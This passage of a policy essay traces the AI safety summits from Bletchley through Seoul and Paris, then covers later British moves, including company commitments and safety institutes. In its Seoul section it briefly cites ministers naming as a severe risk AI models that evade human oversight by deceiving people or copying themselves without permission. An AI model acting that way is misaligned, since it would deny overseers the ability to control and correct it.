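In June, Sunak announced the three companies' promise of early access. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody knew what they would share. In November, Sunak presented early access as an achievement of the summit, but TIME could not establish what was new about it. He did not say whether governments would receive a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or could only send it questions, as a customer does. The difference matters for safety testing because people with the weights can examine and alter the model.

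The November plan included seven more companies than June's, and other governments had joined it. It was still voluntary and left the form of access to later negotiation.

The American institute made some progress on the same basis. In its first year, it signed testing and research agreements with leading companies and finished testing one new advanced model before its release, according to the US Department of Commerce. In Britain, the voluntary approach caused a public dispute in August 2025, when 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety pledges. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. The complaint was about disclosure rather than the institute's access, but Parliament cannot judge whether early access is working if it does not know what was tested or when.

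### Was it a success?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that both agreements were thin on detail and called the Musk interview "silly", but argued that without Bletchley there would have been no summit at all, rather than a better one. He added that no comparable meeting took place while engineers were building the internet, and its users still suffer from its security flaws. Gill was also favourable, judging the results narrow but close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

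Critics wanted the summit to produce more than discussion. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes", and Kak saw "complete industry capture". *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, a Guardian article co-written by Max von Thun of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, accused the organisers of favouring large companies over civil society and far-fetched dangers over everyday ones.

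Martin is more convincing than the critics on whether the summit was worth holding. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had said it was not meant to produce a blueprint for global legislation, so the lack of one is a weak objection. The charge of "complete" capture is also too strong, since participants discussed making developers prove their models safe. But the companies left with only voluntary obligations, and the critics were right that the people most exposed to present harms had little say. Martin partly shared their worry about priorities. Governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while ordinary software flaws allowed theft on an industrial scale. Martin feared that hype about extinction could similarly divert effort from nearer dangers.

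## How the Seoul and Paris summits moved away from safety

No article by Clarke about the Seoul or Paris summit has been found. Politico covered the Paris summit, and The Week's *The AI arms race* quotes Politico reporter Pieter Haeck, who noted that the summit's declaration "mentioned safety only three times". Safety had been the reason for meeting at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Most of the move away from safety came at Paris, but critics were already complaining about it at Seoul.

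### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts called the event the AI Seoul Summit, leaving out "safety", and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Inclusivity mostly meant sharing the benefits of AI more widely, including with developing countries.

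Critics said the new themes diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw some merit in this criticism. Clifford had defended Bletchley's narrow agenda by saying other bodies already covered the rest, a defence that weakens as the agenda broadens.

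Yet at Seoul, ministers were more specific about AI's dangers than governments had been at Bletchley. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the ministers' statement. In it, 27 countries and the EU agreed that a model could pose "severe risks" if it gave terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

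The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe if nothing is done to reduce them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never agreed to develop shared thresholds of this kind. China was invited to the ministers' meeting but is not among the signatories.

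The leaders, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, agreed to build a network of safety institutes. At Bletchley, only Britain and the United States had announced institutes. Japan, South Korea and Canada had since announced their own, and the EU suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. Members of the network might share information about models, monitor harmful incidents and design tests together, but the leaders made no detailed commitments to do so.

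### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. According to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, four more joined just before the Paris summit: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

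AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the French summit, setting thresholds for risks it considered intolerable and giving examples of models that would cross them. It would assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that safeguards had brought the risk back down. If no safeguard was good enough, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

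That last promise is stronger than anything governments asked of companies at Bletchley, but outsiders would have trouble checking it. The company chooses the threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed it. It can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information, though it should share more with its government. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments. Nobody is responsible for inspecting the companies, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

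Anyone can check whether a framework exists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by the AI evaluator METR, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All twelve were among the 20 companies that had signed the commitments. METR counted no policy from the other eight, which included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only French one.

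### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. "Action" largely meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European programme.

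France had planned to broaden the summit beyond safety before Donald Trump won the election. Around the time of the Seoul summit, about half a year before his victory, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. Trump's return to office three weeks before the Paris summit made the shift sharper.

Safety got less than a fifth of the attention in Paris, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction. Organisations that wanted to present new security threats, or the companies' safety frameworks, had to hire hotel rooms around the city. The International AI Safety Report, the full version of the study that Britain had commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley, had been published only days earlier and was discussed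 in a back room. CSIS also found safety "far from the center stage", although Bengio was busy at the side events.

Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that there was little discussion of present harms at the summit either. This is some evidence against the theory that fear of extinction had been crowding them out, since the summit hardly discussed extinction. It did cover two subjects that Bletchley had neglected, AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

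The American vice president, JD Vance, gave the most quoted speech. "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. According to The Spectator's transcript, he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Much of the speech was about European law. Vance accused the Digital Services Act of forcing American companies into censorship, and said the EU's data protection rules made selling there too complicated for small firms. He offered to work with partners, but not with authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. He left before von der Leyen spoke, even though her message was also mostly about growth.

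### The declaration and the two refusals

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris declaration. Washington reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the Americans had demanded a text with no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final version doesn't mention existential risk, but it covers the environment a good deal and refers several times to UN agreements.

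Britain's spokesperson gave different reasons, saying the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports a vaguer explanation from Keir Starmer's spokesperson, that signing was not in the country's interest. The complaint about security is fair, because the declaration contains nothing on weapons, cyberattacks or national security. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with the United States, but it did not say so.

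| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Damage to the reliability of information; unequal access to AI; concentrated markets |
| What governments agreed to do | Share research, develop national policies, meet again | Build a network of safety institutes; propose thresholds for severe risk | Launch a platform for public-interest AI; study its effects on energy and jobs |
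| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| US, Britain and China | All three | US and Britain | China |

The signatories in the last column come from the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada; CSIS counts 61. Four other governments signed the ministers' statement at Seoul but are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. CSIS correctly calls the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the three, but it exaggerates the contrast by crediting Seoul with only eleven signatories, which leaves out the ministers' statement.

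China signed the general declarations at Bletchley and Paris but did not join the more detailed agreements on testing and thresholds.

Haeck's count of three mentions of "safety" is right if one leaves out the name of the Bletchley summit. The Seoul leaders had used the word eight times in a text of about the same length. Word counts are a crude test, however, and what happened to the earlier promises matters more. An early draft seen by MLex committed the signatories to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments. This would have started to fix the main weakness of the companies' promises, which was that nobody was checking them. In the final version, the signatories only "note" those commitments. The negotiators also removed the mention of the safety institute network's work, and the final text does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose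 before Paris.

### A correction or a mistake?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was pleased with the result. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argues that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed by talk of extinction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted "AI safety", a phrase loose enough to cover real dangers while soothing the doomers. He saw Paris as a chance to separate the real dangers from the talk of extinction. He thinks governments should concentrate on weapons made by non-experts, disinformation and cyberattacks, and address these dangers in the models themselves instead of leaving them to the businesses that use the models. MacCarthy wanted Britain and the United States to sign the declaration, and called their refusal a "missed opportunity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called the summit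 a "missed opportunity", but for nearly the opposite reason.

This is partly right. The safety institutes did spend much of their time on the dangers MacCarthy lists, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the Paris declaration is poor evidence of a turn towards "genuine" risks, because the signatories left out both extinction and the dangers on MacCarthy's list, apart from a promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The claim that Seoul emphasised safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns" is also mistaken, since the ministers gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections of the statement.

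Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks governments abandoned AI safety just as it was becoming urgent. In this account, Bletchley was unusual because governments there took seriously the possibility that the leading companies would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By the time of the Paris summit, Amodei expected systems better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks perhaps as early as 2026, and models were quickly passing tests designed to be hard for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the executives' forecasts too serious to ignore, though not proven. Even a sceptic can accept this, because a government that waits for proof will have little time left to prepare.

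The two authors disagree about whether losing control of AI is a real danger. They agree more than their tone suggests about what governments should do next, since both want public institutes to test the most advanced models. Ó hÉigeartaigh even advised against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought that putting extreme risks, economic growth and social inequality on one agenda would set their supporters against each other and produce weak agreements on all of them. Separate talks on a few advanced models might also be easier for Washington to accept, because they would not require regulation of the whole economy. These are good practical reasons, but specialists can't make companies keep their promises, and a summit at least brings together the people who could.

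### Where the work went

Three days after Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute would change "Safety" in its name to "Security". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

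MacCarthy took the new name as a sign that Britain was leaving speculative fears behind, but hoped the institute would not neglect bias. The government had already said it would not focus on bias, and it still held the fear that MacCarthy found most far-fetched. According to RUSI, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The renaming therefore removed bias, a present harm, from the institute's work more clearly than it removed existential risk.

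The scientific work also continued. Bengio's report came out in January 2025, and two updates followed that year. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management but makes no policy recommendations, so governments still have to decide what to do with the evidence. China responded to calls for a Chinese safety institute by announcing its own body, though CSIS notes that it works differently from the British and American institutes.

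Some European officials were so disappointed by Paris that they considered asking for an end to the summits. India nevertheless hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. It was called the AI Impact Summit, and like the AI Action Summit in Paris, its name left out safety, the original purpose of the series.

Only some of the safety work moved to other bodies. The institutes continued testing, and Bengio continued to lead the review of evidence. No international body took on the job of holding companies to the promises they made at Seoul, and the Paris negotiators had deleted the sentence that might have created one.

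The subject returned to high politics in 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister. In July the Carnegie Endowment said that Conservative and Labour governments had spent three years building up Britain's AI capabilities and influence abroad. It also warned that a few American and Chinese companies controlled the most advanced systems, and that Britain could not be sure of access to them. Britain therefore has an obvious interest in international rules.

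On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

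The Seoul commitments lacked independent checks, and getting G20 members China and the United States to agree to them will be hard. China signed neither of the governments' texts at Seoul, and the United States refused the far milder one at Paris. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Slow talks could therefore delay British legislation.
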